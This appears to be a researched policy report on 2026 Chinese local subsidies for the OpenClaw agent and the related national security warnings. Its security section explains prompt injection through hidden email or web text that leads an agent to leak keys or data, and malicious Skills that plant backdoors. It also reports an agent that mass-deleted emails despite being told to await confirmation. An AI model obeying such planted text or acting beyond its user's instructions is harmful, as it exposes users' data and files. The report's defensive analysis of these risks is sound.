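| Place | Rate | Cap (yuan) | Most for a 1 million project | Most for a 6 million project | Most for a 15 million project |
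|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 20% | 2 million | 200,000 | 1.2 million | 2 million |
| Longgang | 40% | 2 million | 400,000 | 2 million | 2 million |
| Changshu | 30% | 1 million | 300,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Qixia | 20% | 1 million | 200,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

Longgang would offer more than Wuxi for projects under 10 million yuan and the same for larger ones. Changshu offers more than Wuxi for projects under 5 million yuan and less for larger ones.

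The conditions probably matter as much as the rates. In Wuxi, the manufacturer would have to be chosen in an annual selection, and the refund covers only technology and products it had bought. Longgang's vouchers also cover systems that a company builds itself, and the text mentions no competitive selection, so more companies could expect support. However, Longgang's rate is "no more than" 40 percent, so officials could set a lower one. Changshu requires a completed project that serves manufacturers, and the money might go to the developer rather than the factory. Qixia counts research spending, which might exclude ordinary equipment.

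Longgang's scheme for industry-leading demonstration projects is more comparable to Wuxi's annual selection. It pays up to 50 percent, capped at 4 million yuan, so the 6-million-yuan project could receive up to 3 million, two and a half times Wuxi's maximum.

The ranking changes for solo founders, who rarely have 6 million yuan to spend. Wuxi offered office space for the longest period, up to three years rent-free, compared with up to 18 months at reduced rent in Longgang and one free month in Changshu. But Longgang would also house the founder for up to two months, and Hefei and Qixia would help pay for models. A programmer who works from home and doesn't need an office might sensibly choose Qixia over Wuxi.

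### What was different about Wuxi

Some other local governments also targeted manufacturing, but Wuxi generally emphasised it more. Changshu offered money for industrial models and agent projects in manufacturing, and Qixia singled out quality inspection and predicting equipment failures, the same two uses as in Wuxi's measure on industrial models. Wuxi reserved its largest sum for technologies such as robots and automated inspection, whereas the largest sums in Longgang and Hefei were open to a much wider range of businesses, and those in Changshu depended on the founder's place in a talent programme.

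Wuxi also proposed security requirements for the software, including a compulsory check that each OpenClaw deployment works with Chinese-made hardware and software. Longgang's ten measures contain no security conditions for agents. Changshu proposed to support companies that test and certify Skills, and Qixia offered advice on data compliance, but developers would not have to use either service.

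Wuxi's 5 million yuan is less than Longgang's 10 million, but the published summaries of Wuxi's draft don't mention equity investment, so a company that won the money would apparently keep all its shares.

### Shanghai and Beijing

Neither Shanghai nor Beijing issued incentives specifically for OpenClaw in March, according to Cheng. Shanghai ran a developer competition instead. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* adds that the city helped start-ups find business partners and investors. Shanghai's Lin-gang area opened another contest on 29 April and gave each entrant an OpenClaw agent, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Lin-gang launches global OPC AI challenge*.

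Shanghai had less need for a special policy because its general AI measures already covered agents. They include 100 million yuan in training-data vouchers, which agent developers can use, and up to 50 million yuan per project for key technologies. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization also lists support for up to 20 percent of the cost of model demonstration projects, the same rate as Wuxi's, with a cap of 10 million yuan, five times Wuxi's. Shanghai's lack of an OpenClaw package is therefore only weak evidence that it was less interested in agents.

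Beijing's first comparable document was the sub-centre's April draft for one-person companies. Cheng describes both cities as setting limits in this period more than promoting the software.

### Why so many places acted at once

Jiemian News attributes the rush mainly to competition for start-ups, and calls the local governments' motive "largely economic". One-person companies are easy to compete for because, unlike a chip factory, they can move within days. The locations also fit this explanation. Five of the nine places that named OpenClaw, including Wuxi, are in Jiangsu, where a founder can change cities and stay close to customers and family. Xinhua's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026) reports about 90 communities for such companies nationwide in March and more than 800 by the end of August.

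Cheng thinks districts used to compete for firms and jobs, and now compete to host as many running agents and use as much computing power as possible. Cheng's consultancy, Sinolytics, concludes that businesses can therefore bargain harder over where they deploy. Free deployment and computing vouchers are consistent with Cheng's view, but the evidence is thin. Longgang's draft sets no target for agents or computing, and much of what it offers (flats, desks, settlement payments for graduates) is a familiar way to attract people.

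National signals such as the government work report also played a part. Longgang cited a central government report that backed humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, according to Reuters. These signals explain why officials felt safe spending money on AI, but they explain less well why officials chose OpenClaw, on which the central government had no unified policy. One state-backed computing service, the National Supercomputing Internet Platform, did help users. China Policy reports that it gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens for two weeks, then charged 0.1 yuan per million. At that price 100 million tokens cost 10 yuan, so light users, at least, would have gained almost nothing from a local token subsidy.

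An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia anonymously, "I think a lot of these moves are simply following the trend." She said her city was preparing an OpenClaw policy even though the whole province had little foundation for an AI industry. Officials had to keep talking about AI, she said, because otherwise "you may appear to lag behind". A year earlier her government had pushed the Chinese model DeepSeek just as hard, but its staff now mostly used ByteDance's Doubao.

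This is one person's view, but research on local government describes the same behaviour. Tang and Wang (2021), in *行为模仿*, distinguish four kinds of imitation among Chinese local governments: imitating to learn, to borrow strength from others, to show the central government where they stand, and to go along with the crowd. Copying also protects officials from risk, because they may have to explain why they passed up a boom, whereas if they join one and it fails, eight other places will have made the same choice.

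The drafts contain signs of copying. Changshu's refund for agent projects has nearly the same wording as Longgang's, with 30 percent in place of 40 and 1 million yuan in place of 2 million. The two also share a heading on "exclusive" data services for OpenClaw and a sentence on computing for new members of recognised communities. Chinese subsidy rules share many stock phrases, so some overlap would occur anyway. But Changshu published its draft two days after Longgang, and one of those days was a Sunday, so its officials seem likely to have consulted Longgang's text.

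### Do the subsidies only move companies around?

Cheng calls the packages "nearly identical" in their tools: free deployment, computing subsidies and programmes for one-person companies. If every district offers the same kinds of support, a founder may pick the best deal. The subsidy then moves a company from one district to another at the country's expense.

In 2024, two years before the OpenClaw drafts, Sun Zhiyan, a researcher at the Development Research Center, a think tank under the State Council, argued for national rules on local incentives in general. *Competition of Local Economic Incentive Policies and Transformation for High-Quality Development* (Sun, 2024) examined government subsidies to more than 400 listed Chinese companies. It recommends that the rules cover how local governments design, monitor and evaluate incentives, to control what it calls "zero-sum" competition. It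 also recommends that governments gradually shift support from attracting investment to innovation and good jobs, and withdraw incentives that distort fair competition between regions.

Parts of the March drafts fit that description. Longgang would give free lodging to companies "newly registered or newly moved" into the district, so a firm relocating from Wuxi would qualify just as a new one would. Wuxi's living allowance is likewise for people who come to the zone from elsewhere. Other measures look less like poaching. A Longgang manufacturer could use a voucher to install an agent without relocating, though it might have bought the agent anyway.

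Copying may also produce bad policy even when nobody relocates. *产业补贴政策的追随行为* (Feng, Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds that Chinese local governments match their support for an industry to that of leading cities nearby, partly through officials who know each other. The effect is negative on average, but the results improve considerably when the follower resembles the leader or when the industry suits what the follower already has.

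By that standard, Wuxi's draft looks better than most because its largest award suits the zone's existing industry. The anonymous official's province has a policy on the way but little industry to apply it to, which is closer to the case where Feng and colleagues would expect copying to do badly.

The usual defence of several districts trying the same idea is that China uses small local trials to find out whether a policy works. China Policy takes a version of this view, observing that the central authorities appeared to be "tacitly allowing local experimentation" while remaining cautious about security. *产业政策优化、地方经济竞争与官员的“理性选择”* (Zheng, Dai and Wang, 2024) offers broader evidence, tracking the industries that 254 Chinese cities chose to support in their annual work reports from 2008 to 2018. It finds that officials kept trying new policies and dropping those that worked poorly, and that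 these changes helped local growth. The policies that survived also raised innovation in the industries they supported.

The findings of the two 2024 studies can both be true, because a city may copy a policy that suits it badly, then drop it and do better as a result. The city still spends money in the meantime, and the improvement depends on officials noticing the failure. The DeepSeek episode shows that a local campaign can easily fade without anyone announcing a result.

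Wuxi's focus on factories, West Taihu's fund and Longgang's vouchers differ enough that comparing how the companies fare could show which kinds of support work better. Comparing a dozen versions of free installation would show much less. Longgang's draft policy would run for three years, long enough to collect such evidence, but none of its ten measures provides for an evaluation.

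## Risk warnings, the Global Times experts and Wuxi's security conditions, February to March 2026

Warnings about OpenClaw began a month before any Chinese district offered subsidies for it. By the time Wuxi high-tech zone published its draft, the industry ministry had called some installations risky. The zone's officials included security conditions with the subsidies. Most of the detailed national guidance appeared in the two weeks after the draft.

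### The warnings in order

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the first alert on 5 February. Its monitoring had found copies of OpenClaw whose default or badly chosen settings made them easy to attack and likely to leak information. Around the start of March, an account affiliated with the National Administration of State Secrets Protection urged government agencies to be extremely cautious. According to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026), the account pointed to fast-rising downloads from Chinese internet addresses. Since January, OpenClaw's Chinese documentation had also drawn more views than any version except the English one.

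On Sunday 8 March, Xinhua published an introduction to OpenClaw on its WeChat account, together with a risk warning. Wuxi's draft came out the next day.

CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issued its alert on the evening of Tuesday 10 March. It called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). An attacker who found a way in could easily take over the whole system. CNCERT advised people to tighten network controls, check where add-ons came from and install security updates, but did not tell them to stop using the software.

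Three more central moves became public on Wednesday 11 March:

- Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices in recent days warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to tell their superiors about any copies already installed, for security checks and possible removal.
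- The industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database published guidelines for offices, IT operations, personal assistants and financial trading. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that they took the form of "six dos and six don'ts".
- The People's Bank of China, the central bank, called at its technology conference for "proactive yet prudent" management of AI in finance.

The ministry's guidelines are more practical than its February alert. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, users should run the latest official version, minimise its exposure to the internet, give it the fewest permissions possible and guard against browser hijacking. They should not use copies from third-party sites, install it with an administrator account, turn off the logs or add Skills that require passwords. The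 database also included a warning that connecting a chat app could give OpenClaw excessive power to read, change and delete files. That advice is awkward because people usually give the agent instructions through a chat app. Caixin Global reported that Tencent had just launched QClaw, which let people control OpenClaw from inside WeChat.

It is unclear how strict the notices to state bodies were. The Tom's Hardware headline calls them a ban, but the article says the central government "warned" agencies and enterprises. The Hacker News (2026) also calls them a ban and repeats a report that they covered the families of military personnel. Bloomberg Law relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The wording may have varied between institutions.

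Several bank employees said their banks' internal networks already strictly restricted such tools, according to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026). Some brokerages were nevertheless trying OpenClaw for organising data, writing reports and automating research on trading strategies.

On 13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that a rapidly growing number of OpenClaw installations were open to the public internet (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China released joint guidelines for individuals, enterprises, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The guidelines advised individuals, for example, to install OpenClaw only on dedicated devices, which many buyers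 of new computers were already doing.

### What can go wrong

CNCERT's alert covered prompt injection, misunderstood commands, malicious Skills and known flaws in OpenClaw's code. Known flaws are a risk in any software, because attackers can use a published weakness against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. The other three risks have more to do with how agents work.

OpenClaw's Gateway, which receives the user's messages, can also let in an attacker if its settings leave it exposed. According to Shanghai Jian Qiao University's notice on safe use, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, older versions accepted connections from any network the machine was on, rather than only from the machine itself. A home router usually blocks strangers from reaching a laptop, but a rented server often has a public address, so without a firewall anyone on the internet could try to connect. The notice puts the number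 of exposed copies worldwide at more than 340,000.

Some of those copies may still have had a password, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. But Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) reports that researchers found many control interfaces online that gave full access to chat histories, email credentials and files. Liao and Chen repeat a story from social media about a programmer who made his browser reachable from the internet through remote-desktop software while using OpenClaw. A few days later, fraudulent purchases had nearly used up his credit card limit. The fault in that story was in how he set up the remote desktop.

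Prompt injection works even on a machine that no outsider can connect to. When the agent searches a mailbox for last month's electricity bill, it may find an attacker's email containing a line of white text on a white background. The user doesn't notice the line, but OpenClaw adds the email's text to the conversation and passes it to the language model. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which instructions to follow. It may return a tool call that serves the attacker, which OpenClaw then carries out with the user's permissions. Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026) includes CNCERT's example, in which hidden text on a web page makes the agent leak the user's system keys.

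A malicious Skill gives the attacker a more direct route, because the user installs it on purpose. It can steal keys, open a backdoor for later access or make the computer part of a botnet, a network of machines under a hacker's control. CNCERT said that several OpenClaw add-ons were malicious or potentially risky. According to the Global Times report, CNCERT advised users to install only add-ons from trusted sources that had passed signature verification, a check that nobody has altered the file since its publisher released it. It also recommended turning off automatic updates for add-ons, presumably because a harmless Skill can become harmful in its next version. OpenClaw itself still needs to be updated promptly.

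Agents can delete data by mistake even when no one is attacking them. Fudan University describes a case in which a woman responsible for operational safety at Meta's superintelligence lab tested an agent on a simulated mailbox for weeks before giving it her real one. She repeatedly told it not to act without her confirmation, but it began deleting emails at high speed. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. One explanation is that the mailbox was so large that OpenClaw compressed the conversation to make it fit and lost her instruction.

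The Jian Qiao notice adds that such errors are especially common with small or old models. This matters for one-person companies because a founder trying to save on tokens will be tempted to use those models.

Any of these failures can leak data. Some Chinese users reported that their agents had given strangers personal information, company finances and IP addresses, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026). Others had run up large bills by leaving agents running in the background. Science and Technology Daily's *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (2026) reports that some users spent several hundred yuan a day. It also says experts worry most about people giving an agent too much authority, and less about errors in its code.

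The freelance installers were also a risk, because they could plant malicious software or copy the API keys used to pay for the model. One installer interviewed for City News Service's *AI agent tool goes viral in China* had no technical background and received several orders a day, mostly from clients who worked in film, media, finance or technology. Even if he was honest, he may have left the agent with the settings the ministry had warned about.

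### What the Global Times reported

The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published its article at 9:03 p.m. on 8 March, the day before Wuxi published its draft. The article was mainly about Xinhua's warning and the excitement on social media, and the only local policy it mentions is Longgang's.

The article cites one expert, Liu Dingding, whom it calls a veteran industry analyst without naming an employer. Liu believed the big internet companies were enthusiastic because OpenClaw would create a market for their cloud services. He agreed that the technology carried potential risks and thought "homegrown alternatives" could address some of them in future. The article doesn't report which risks he meant or how a Chinese product would reduce them.

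Kevin Lin, the other person the paper interviewed, is a technology enthusiast who had recently installed OpenClaw. He liked giving it work through his messaging apps when he was without his laptop, and he noted that its ability depends greatly on the underlying model. The article didn't present him as a security expert or report any view from him on the dangers. It also included a comment from a user of the social network X with about 17,000 followers, who praised China's enthusiasm for technology.

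The coverage shows only that one industry analyst accepted that OpenClaw was risky and expected Chinese products to help somewhat. Neither Liu nor Lin assessed Wuxi's subsidies. The newspaper's later report on CNCERT's alert quotes no outside expert and doesn't mention Wuxi.

Liu's point about Chinese alternatives is right for some risks. A Chinese company could ship safer default settings, keep data on servers in China and continue to supply updates during a trade dispute. But a Chinese agent that reads web pages and email would be exposed to the same hidden instructions. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* attributes prompt injection, vulnerable plug-ins and data leaks to OpenClaw's architecture, and a product with the same architecture would have the same problems. For example, the Global Times article reports that Xiaomi had just begun an invitation-only test of its own agent,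 miclaw, and advised testers to back up their data and use the agent in a controlled environment.

The newspaper later took a much firmer position than Liu's in a July editorial about Claude Code, an American programming tool, after the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning about backdoors in it. The editorial, also published by People's Daily Online as *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), argued that real security requires "independent and controllable capabilities" throughout the hardware and software supply chain. Wuxi's draft had already applied a version of this idea to OpenClaw.

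### The conditions in Wuxi's draft

Huanqiu's summary of the draft contains five security and compliance measures. These came a day before CNCERT's alert and two days before the ministry's guidelines, so the zone's officials did not take them from either document, although they could have read the ministry's February alert.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it would help with | What it would miss |
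|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic adaptation certification | Anyone deploying OpenClaw, as worded | Dependence on foreign chips and software | Prompt injection, malicious Skills, mistakes |
| Least privilege | Cloud platforms offering OpenClaw | The damage from attacks and mistakes | Misuse of permissions the task really needs |
| No access to sensitive data directories | Cloud platforms offering OpenClaw | Theft or deletion of protected files | Data in mailboxes and other connected services |
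| Regular attack drills | Cloud platforms offering OpenClaw | Exposed settings and known flaws | New problems between drills |
| AI compliance service centre, to be explored | Companies | Legal questions about data and intellectual property | Attacks and accidents |

The compulsory certification that OpenClaw works with Chinese-made hardware and software is meant to reduce supply-chain risk, a concern for a district with many chip companies. If a foreign supplier stopped selling processors or an operating system to China, a certified deployment could presumably keep running on domestic ones.

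Compatibility with Chinese processors has little to do with the risks in CNCERT's alert. A deployment could run perfectly on a Chinese processor and still follow a hidden instruction in an email, because the weakness is in how the model processes text. A certifier might also inspect default settings or test for known flaws, but the summary lists no such checks.

Certification could increase the risk from outdated software. The ministry tells users to run the latest official version because old versions contain flaws that attackers know about. If every update needed a new certificate, users would have to run an older version while they waited for certification. The summary doesn't specify whether a certificate would cover later versions, who would issue it or how long that would take. Users might also struggle to distinguish a modified Chinese version from the third-party copies that the ministry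 advises against.

**Least privilege** is the most useful of the conditions. It gives a program only the access its task requires, so an agent that files invoices might be able to read one folder and write to one spreadsheet. An attacker who tricks it would get the invoices but not the company's passwords. An agent without permission to delete emails can't delete them by mistake. The woman at Meta relied on an instruction in the conversation, which OpenClaw could lose. A permission that the software enforces outside the model would still have applied.

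This approach falls short when the task itself requires a dangerous combination of permissions. Suppose a one-person company in Wuxi uses a local cloud platform to run an agent that answers customers' emails, which requires it to read the mailbox and send replies. An attacker writes in with a hidden instruction to include the last ten customers' messages in the reply. The data leaks even though the deployment has its certificate and the agent uses only the permissions it needs and never opens a sensitive directory. Restricting the agent to answering the sender wouldn't help, since the attacker is the sender. The founder could approve every reply before it goes out, but this would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

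In the Fudan article, Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, discusses restricting permissions and asking a human to confirm critical actions. He considers both safeguards preliminary because the online environment is complex and unpredictable.

In an early report on the draft, Baptista highlighted the ban on access to sensitive data directories. The ban would give cloud platforms a clear rule that they can enforce in software, whereas the principle of least privilege is vaguer. Its value depends on what counts as sensitive, which the summary does not define.

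A ban on access to folders also does not cover information stored elsewhere. CNCERT noted that OpenClaw can read environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program and which often contain passwords or keys. OpenClaw can also call outside services, so blocking folders on the server would not protect a customer list kept in an online sales system.

In an attack drill, security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. A competent team would quickly notice a Gateway that strangers could reach, and could also plant hidden instructions on a test page or try to install a malicious Skill. Drills could therefore cover more of CNCERT's list than any other condition in the draft, if the platform fixes what the team finds. The draft specifies no frequency beyond "regularly".

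The frequency of drills matters because the software changes so fast that a drill in January would reveal little about a feature added in March. In NYU Tandon's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress*, the computer security professor Justin Cappos says AI companies' engineers are "working around the clock" on new features, which makes it hard for security researchers to keep up.

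The zone promised only to explore the idea of a compliance centre, which would help companies with cross-border data and intellectual property. These are practical problems for a founder whose agent uses an overseas model, because customers' messages may leave China every time the agent calls the model. The centre would give legal advice but wouldn't stop an attack.

The summary includes no check on Skills, although Changshu's draft, published the same day, proposed support for certifying them. It also has no rules on logs, updates or human approval. Jiemian News reported that Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, thought platforms offering AI assistants should carry out security risk assessments. Wuxi's drills come close to that, but the summary doesn't require a platform to pass one before it opens to customers.

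The least-privilege, directory and drill requirements apply only to cloud platforms that provide OpenClaw. A founder who installs it on a laptop would apparently need only the certificate. The zone may have had no practical way to inspect private laptops, but the requirements would also not cover a manufacturer that runs OpenClaw on its own servers. CNCERT warned that an agent could delete "core production data". In a factory, a mistaken command might also damage a machine or hurt someone, and none of the published conditions deals with physical safety.

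The subsidy for free deployment might improve security more than some of the formal conditions would. It would give residents an alternative to paying a stranger to install the agent, and one properly configured cloud service is easier to update than hundreds of home computers. But a mistake in that shared service would affect all its customers at once, so the drills would matter even more.

### Did subsidy and restriction conflict?

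Many observers saw the central and local governments as pursuing different aims. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) describes the central bodies' warnings as an attempt to cool a craze among individuals, companies and local governments. The headline of Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) makes the same point. Cheng writes of a "local sprint" and a "central boundary".

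Different incentives could explain such a split. A district that attracts a popular AI company gets the jobs, the tax revenue and the publicity. If the company's agents leak data, many of the victims may live elsewhere, and national agencies have to deal with the consequences. Local officials therefore have less reason than central ones to worry about security.

The order of events is weaker evidence than it seems that local subsidies provoked CNCERT's alert. The industry ministry had already warned about the same settings in February, before any district had published an offer. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) could easily suggest that the subsidies were the cause, because it mentions the local incentives first and then the alert, which it places after "this widespread adoption". Jiang's account of the alert mentions surging downloads and one-click installation on the big cloud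 platforms, but not local subsidies. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, gave Bloomberg a simpler explanation, which Tom's Hardware repeats, that Chinese regulators usually move very fast but people were adopting agents even faster.

The two policies can also be read as covering different users. The notices in Bloomberg's report concerned office devices at government agencies and state-owned enterprises, while Wuxi's subsidies were for cloud platforms, start-ups and manufacturers. A government can reasonably keep an experimental program away from official files while paying private companies to develop it. The central documents for other users gave advice on safer use, and none of those described above required a district to withdraw its offer.

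Other central actions also fit this reading. According to Tom's Hardware, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology announced on 10 March that it would begin trials of trustworthiness standards for agents later that month. Such trials would make little sense if Beijing wanted to eliminate the agents. China Policy noted that state-backed infrastructure was giving OpenClaw users free tokens while the warnings were coming out. *Security calls for safe-clipping 'lobster' claws* (2026), a China Daily comment published on 12 March, welcomed agents for letting people without coding skills build useful applications and also called for security.

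At least one local government wanted agents for its own work as well as for businesses, though. Shenzhen was already using a "Government Lobster" for official work. Shenzhen Government Online quotes an assurance that the system ran securely on the government's external network with existing cloud protections, and that departments across the country wanted similar products. EyeShenzhen (2026) adds that designated staff oversaw its use. These safeguards may satisfy the notices, which reportedly concerned software on office devices. Longgang's draft also lists government services among the fields in which it would reward OpenClaw projects.

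A state-owned manufacturer in Wuxi could in principle apply for the 20 percent refund on a demonstration project, but if it had received one of the notices, its managers might hesitate to buy anything built on OpenClaw, even for a production line that the notice didn't cover. The warnings could therefore shrink the market for the products that the zone wanted to subsidise, without formally contradicting the subsidies.

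On balance, the second reading fits Wuxi better than the first. The published summary offers nothing for government offices, and several of its conditions resemble what the national agencies recommended in the following days. The more serious conflict was practical, because the zone wanted many people to install an agent quickly, while the agencies wanted each installation to be isolated, limited and up to date, which takes time and skill. Wuxi could have reconciled the two aims by refunding only platforms that had passed a drill and could show their permission limits. The summary calls the limits compulsory but doesn't mention inspections or penalties, or say whether a platform that ignored the limits would lose its subsidy.

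## What became of the offers, April to December 2026

### The Wuxi draft

It is unclear whether the Wuxi high-tech zone ever adopted its draft. Searches in Chinese and English, under the names Wuxi high-tech zone and Xinwu, found no final version, call for applications, list of recipients or record of payment. The zone may still have adopted the draft and announced it only on its own Chinese website or directly to companies in its parks. It may also have moved parts of the draft into other programmes, or dropped it.

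On 9 June, the city's market regulator presented a trial guideline for one-person companies (OPCs) at Magic Cube Space, one of the two communities that the zone had opened in December. Ziniu News' *无锡发布人工智能OPC企业便利化服务指引* (2026) reports that companies in an OPC community can register without proof of premises. Founders can also count a registered dataset towards their company's capital once an assessor has valued it. The Bank of Communications launched an unsecured loan for these companies on the same day. The article mentions neither computing subsidies nor OpenClaw.

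One tenant, Qu Chang, who sells 3D-printed cultural products, got a rent reduction after moving in. This is the closest thing to a record of anyone receiving support in the zone. But it is weak evidence that the draft took effect, because Magic Cube Space was already helping founders before March and the draft offered free rent rather than a reduction.

### The other March drafts

The outcome in Longgang, Changshu and Hefei is also unclear. Longgang's comment period ended on 6 April, and the district could have adopted its measures at any time after that. *Beyond sci-fi* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a community called Starshine opened in Hefei in May, with free offices and help finding orders, and had supported over 30 start-ups by the end of July. The paper doesn't connect Starshine with the high-tech zone's March draft.

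Counts of local policies don't reliably show which ones were adopted. *2026中国OPC白皮书* (2026), an April white paper by OPCquan, a website that catalogues OPC communities, repeats a press count of more than 20 cities and districts that had "issued" special policies by March. The list includes Wuxi and Hefei. Unless the count refers to other policies in those cities, it includes drafts that were still open for comment.

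Evidence that support reached founders is stronger elsewhere in Jiangsu. On 29 October the Xiangcheng high-tech zone in Suzhou handed out its first token vouchers, according to Ziniu News' *苏州相城高新区召开OPC社区高质量建设座谈会* (2026), which gives no amounts. At an incubator by Suzhou's Dushu Lake, founders can move in within a day, register within three days and receive funding after a six-month review. Xinhua's *一人公司破壁记* (2026) reports that the incubator has more than 200 start-ups, about 60 percent of them one-person companies. Neither programme depends on OpenClaw, and the Suzhou Industrial Park had been offering money to young founders since November 2025.

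### Later policies leave out OpenClaw

Most new local policies after mid-March supported one-person companies or AI agents in general. Comparing Wuxi's draft with five of these policies, none of which mentions OpenClaw, shows how the terms changed.

| Place | Status | Free office | Computing and model costs | Cap per company (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxi high-tech zone | Draft, 9 March | Up to 3 years | Computing for research on the zone's platforms | 300,000 a year |
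| Lin-gang, Shanghai | Adopted 25 March, for 3 years | Up to 3 years | Up to 80% of computing, data, models and AI tools | 300,000 a year |
| Beijing sub-centre | Draft, April | Low-cost, no period given | Up to 30% of computing and of model services | 500,000 and 300,000 a year |
| Jiaxing, Zhejiang | Adopted 6 May, to the end of 2027 | Up to 1 year | Computing, no percentage given | 2 million a year |
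| Yangpu, Shanghai | Adopted 13 May, for 1 year | First year | Token vouchers from the community | None stated |
| Zhengzhou airport zone | Announced 11 September | Yes, no period given | Computing and models, no percentage given | 20,000 a month |

Lin-gang's offer is the closest to Wuxi's, with the same rent-free period and 300,000-yuan cap. But it covers model services, so a founder who mostly buys tokens would clearly qualify. On a model bill of 100,000 yuan, Lin-gang would refund up to 80,000, or the whole bill if a university student had founded the company. The Beijing municipal government's draft for the sub-centre would refund up to 30,000, and Wuxi might have refunded nothing.

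A developer with large industrial costs would have done better under the Wuxi draft. The solo developer in the earlier example could have received up to 560,000 yuan from Wuxi, not counting the living allowance. Lin-gang applies a single cap to computing and data costs, so it would pay at most 300,000 yuan. Lin-gang's five priority fields are also mainly digital: cross-border data, digital culture, livestream marketing, software and connected vehicles.

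Yangpu offers most of its money to the organisations that run communities. The Yangpu District government's *关于支持打造 OPC 超级个体社区的若干措施* (2026) offers a community up to 20 million yuan for handing out token vouchers and up to 10 million yuan each for general AI tools, industry-specific agents and professional support teams. The amount a founder gets would depend on the organisation running the community. The district promises to adjust the policy after an annual evaluation. Longgang's draft did not include such a promise.

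Unlike Wuxi, Zhengzhou has published a total for its computing subsidies. Henan Daily's *七项举措、诚意满满* (2026) reports a fund of 10 million yuan a year. A company receiving the maximum every month would get 240,000 yuan a year, so the fund could cover at most 41 such companies, and fewer if some of the money went to computing platforms. The zone would also pay 30 percent of research spending on selected demonstration projects, up to 1 million yuan each.

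Jiaxing's rules, set out in the city government's *嘉兴市支持人工智能OPC创新发展的若干措施（试行）* (2026), took effect on 10 June. It is less clear whether officials in the Beijing sub-centre adopted the April draft. In July, Beijing News' *通州首个“OPC企业开办一件事”服务站投用* (2026) described a new registration service there for one-person companies, with advice on available subsidies, but did not give the draft's status.

Security may be part of the reason the name disappeared. In its official explanation, Lin-gang promises free deployment of "mainstream" AI agents and says it will promote AI tools in a safe and orderly way. The area adopted its measures three days after CNCERT and an industry association published their joint guidelines on OpenClaw. But Lin-gang gave every entrant in its April contest an OpenClaw agent, so officials were evidently willing to use the software. A simpler explanation is that a three-year policy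 shouldn't depend on a single product that was four months old. A developer of OpenClaw Skills could still benefit, since Lin-gang offers up to 1 million yuan a year for tools and skill packages published in major international open-source communities.

National policy moved in the same general direction. Xinhua's *China's "city of the future" builds hub for AI-powered one-person companies* (2026) cites a June action plan that calls for faster development of AI-powered one-person companies, and an October document on creating new kinds of jobs and businesses in AI.

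### Jiangsu's rules and what they mean for Wuxi

Jiangsu's July measures matter most for Wuxi, because they apply to the whole province. The provincial government's *Jiangsu Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development* (2026) lists cheaper computing, more data, easier use of models, housing, legal services and access to real business uses for AI. It gives no sums, so founders would still depend on cities and districts for most of the money.

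The measures set a 10-person limit on which companies count, which would exclude a founder with a dozen employees. That founder would qualify in Hangzhou or Wuhan, where the limit is 20, but not in Hainan, where it is five. Yao Jianhua, a Fudan University professor who studies one-person companies, gave these limits to the magazine Oriental Outlook in *“一人公司”如何行稳致远* (2026). Yao puts Shanghai's limit at 10, but *One-person companies find home in Yangtze River Delta* (Wang, 2026) cites the city's economy commission for a limit of fewer than 20 employees.

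Wuxi's rent subsidy for up to 3,000 square metres would be hard to justify under the provincial definition. The zone could keep it as ordinary support for growing technology companies. The 5 million yuan for robots and inspection would probably fit better in a manufacturing programme.

A month after the province acted, vouchers for computing, models and training data were mostly still at the pilot stage, according to *从“单兵突围”迈向“万马奔腾”* (2026), a field report in Xinhua Daily, Jiangsu's main official newspaper. A founder in Wuxi therefore could not assume that the provincial measures would pay for an agent's tokens.

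### How many communities and companies?

The number of communities grew very fast, but the counts don't agree:

- OPCquan listed 143 in April.
- Yao's team counted 426 communities and related sites in May.
- Xinhua Credit's *《全国OPC发展观察报告（2026）》发布* (2026) uses OPCquan data showing growth from 95 to 618 in the first half of the year.
- Xinhua's total for the end of August was over 800.

OPCquan said in April that its list was incomplete, so some of the later growth must come from adding sites that already existed. Definitions also vary. Xinhua Daily reports that Jiangsu has built just over 100 sites for one-person companies (OPCs), then describes an official-looking phone map that shows more than 250 in Suzhou alone. Yangzhou has turned more than 50 public reading rooms into OPC communities, and one list might count each room while another leaves them all out.

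The white paper's regional figures are inconsistent. It counts 33 communities in Suzhou, Yangzhou, Nanjing and Wuxi combined, but its percentages for the four cities add up to 28 percent of 143, or about 40. Wuxi's share works out to four communities.

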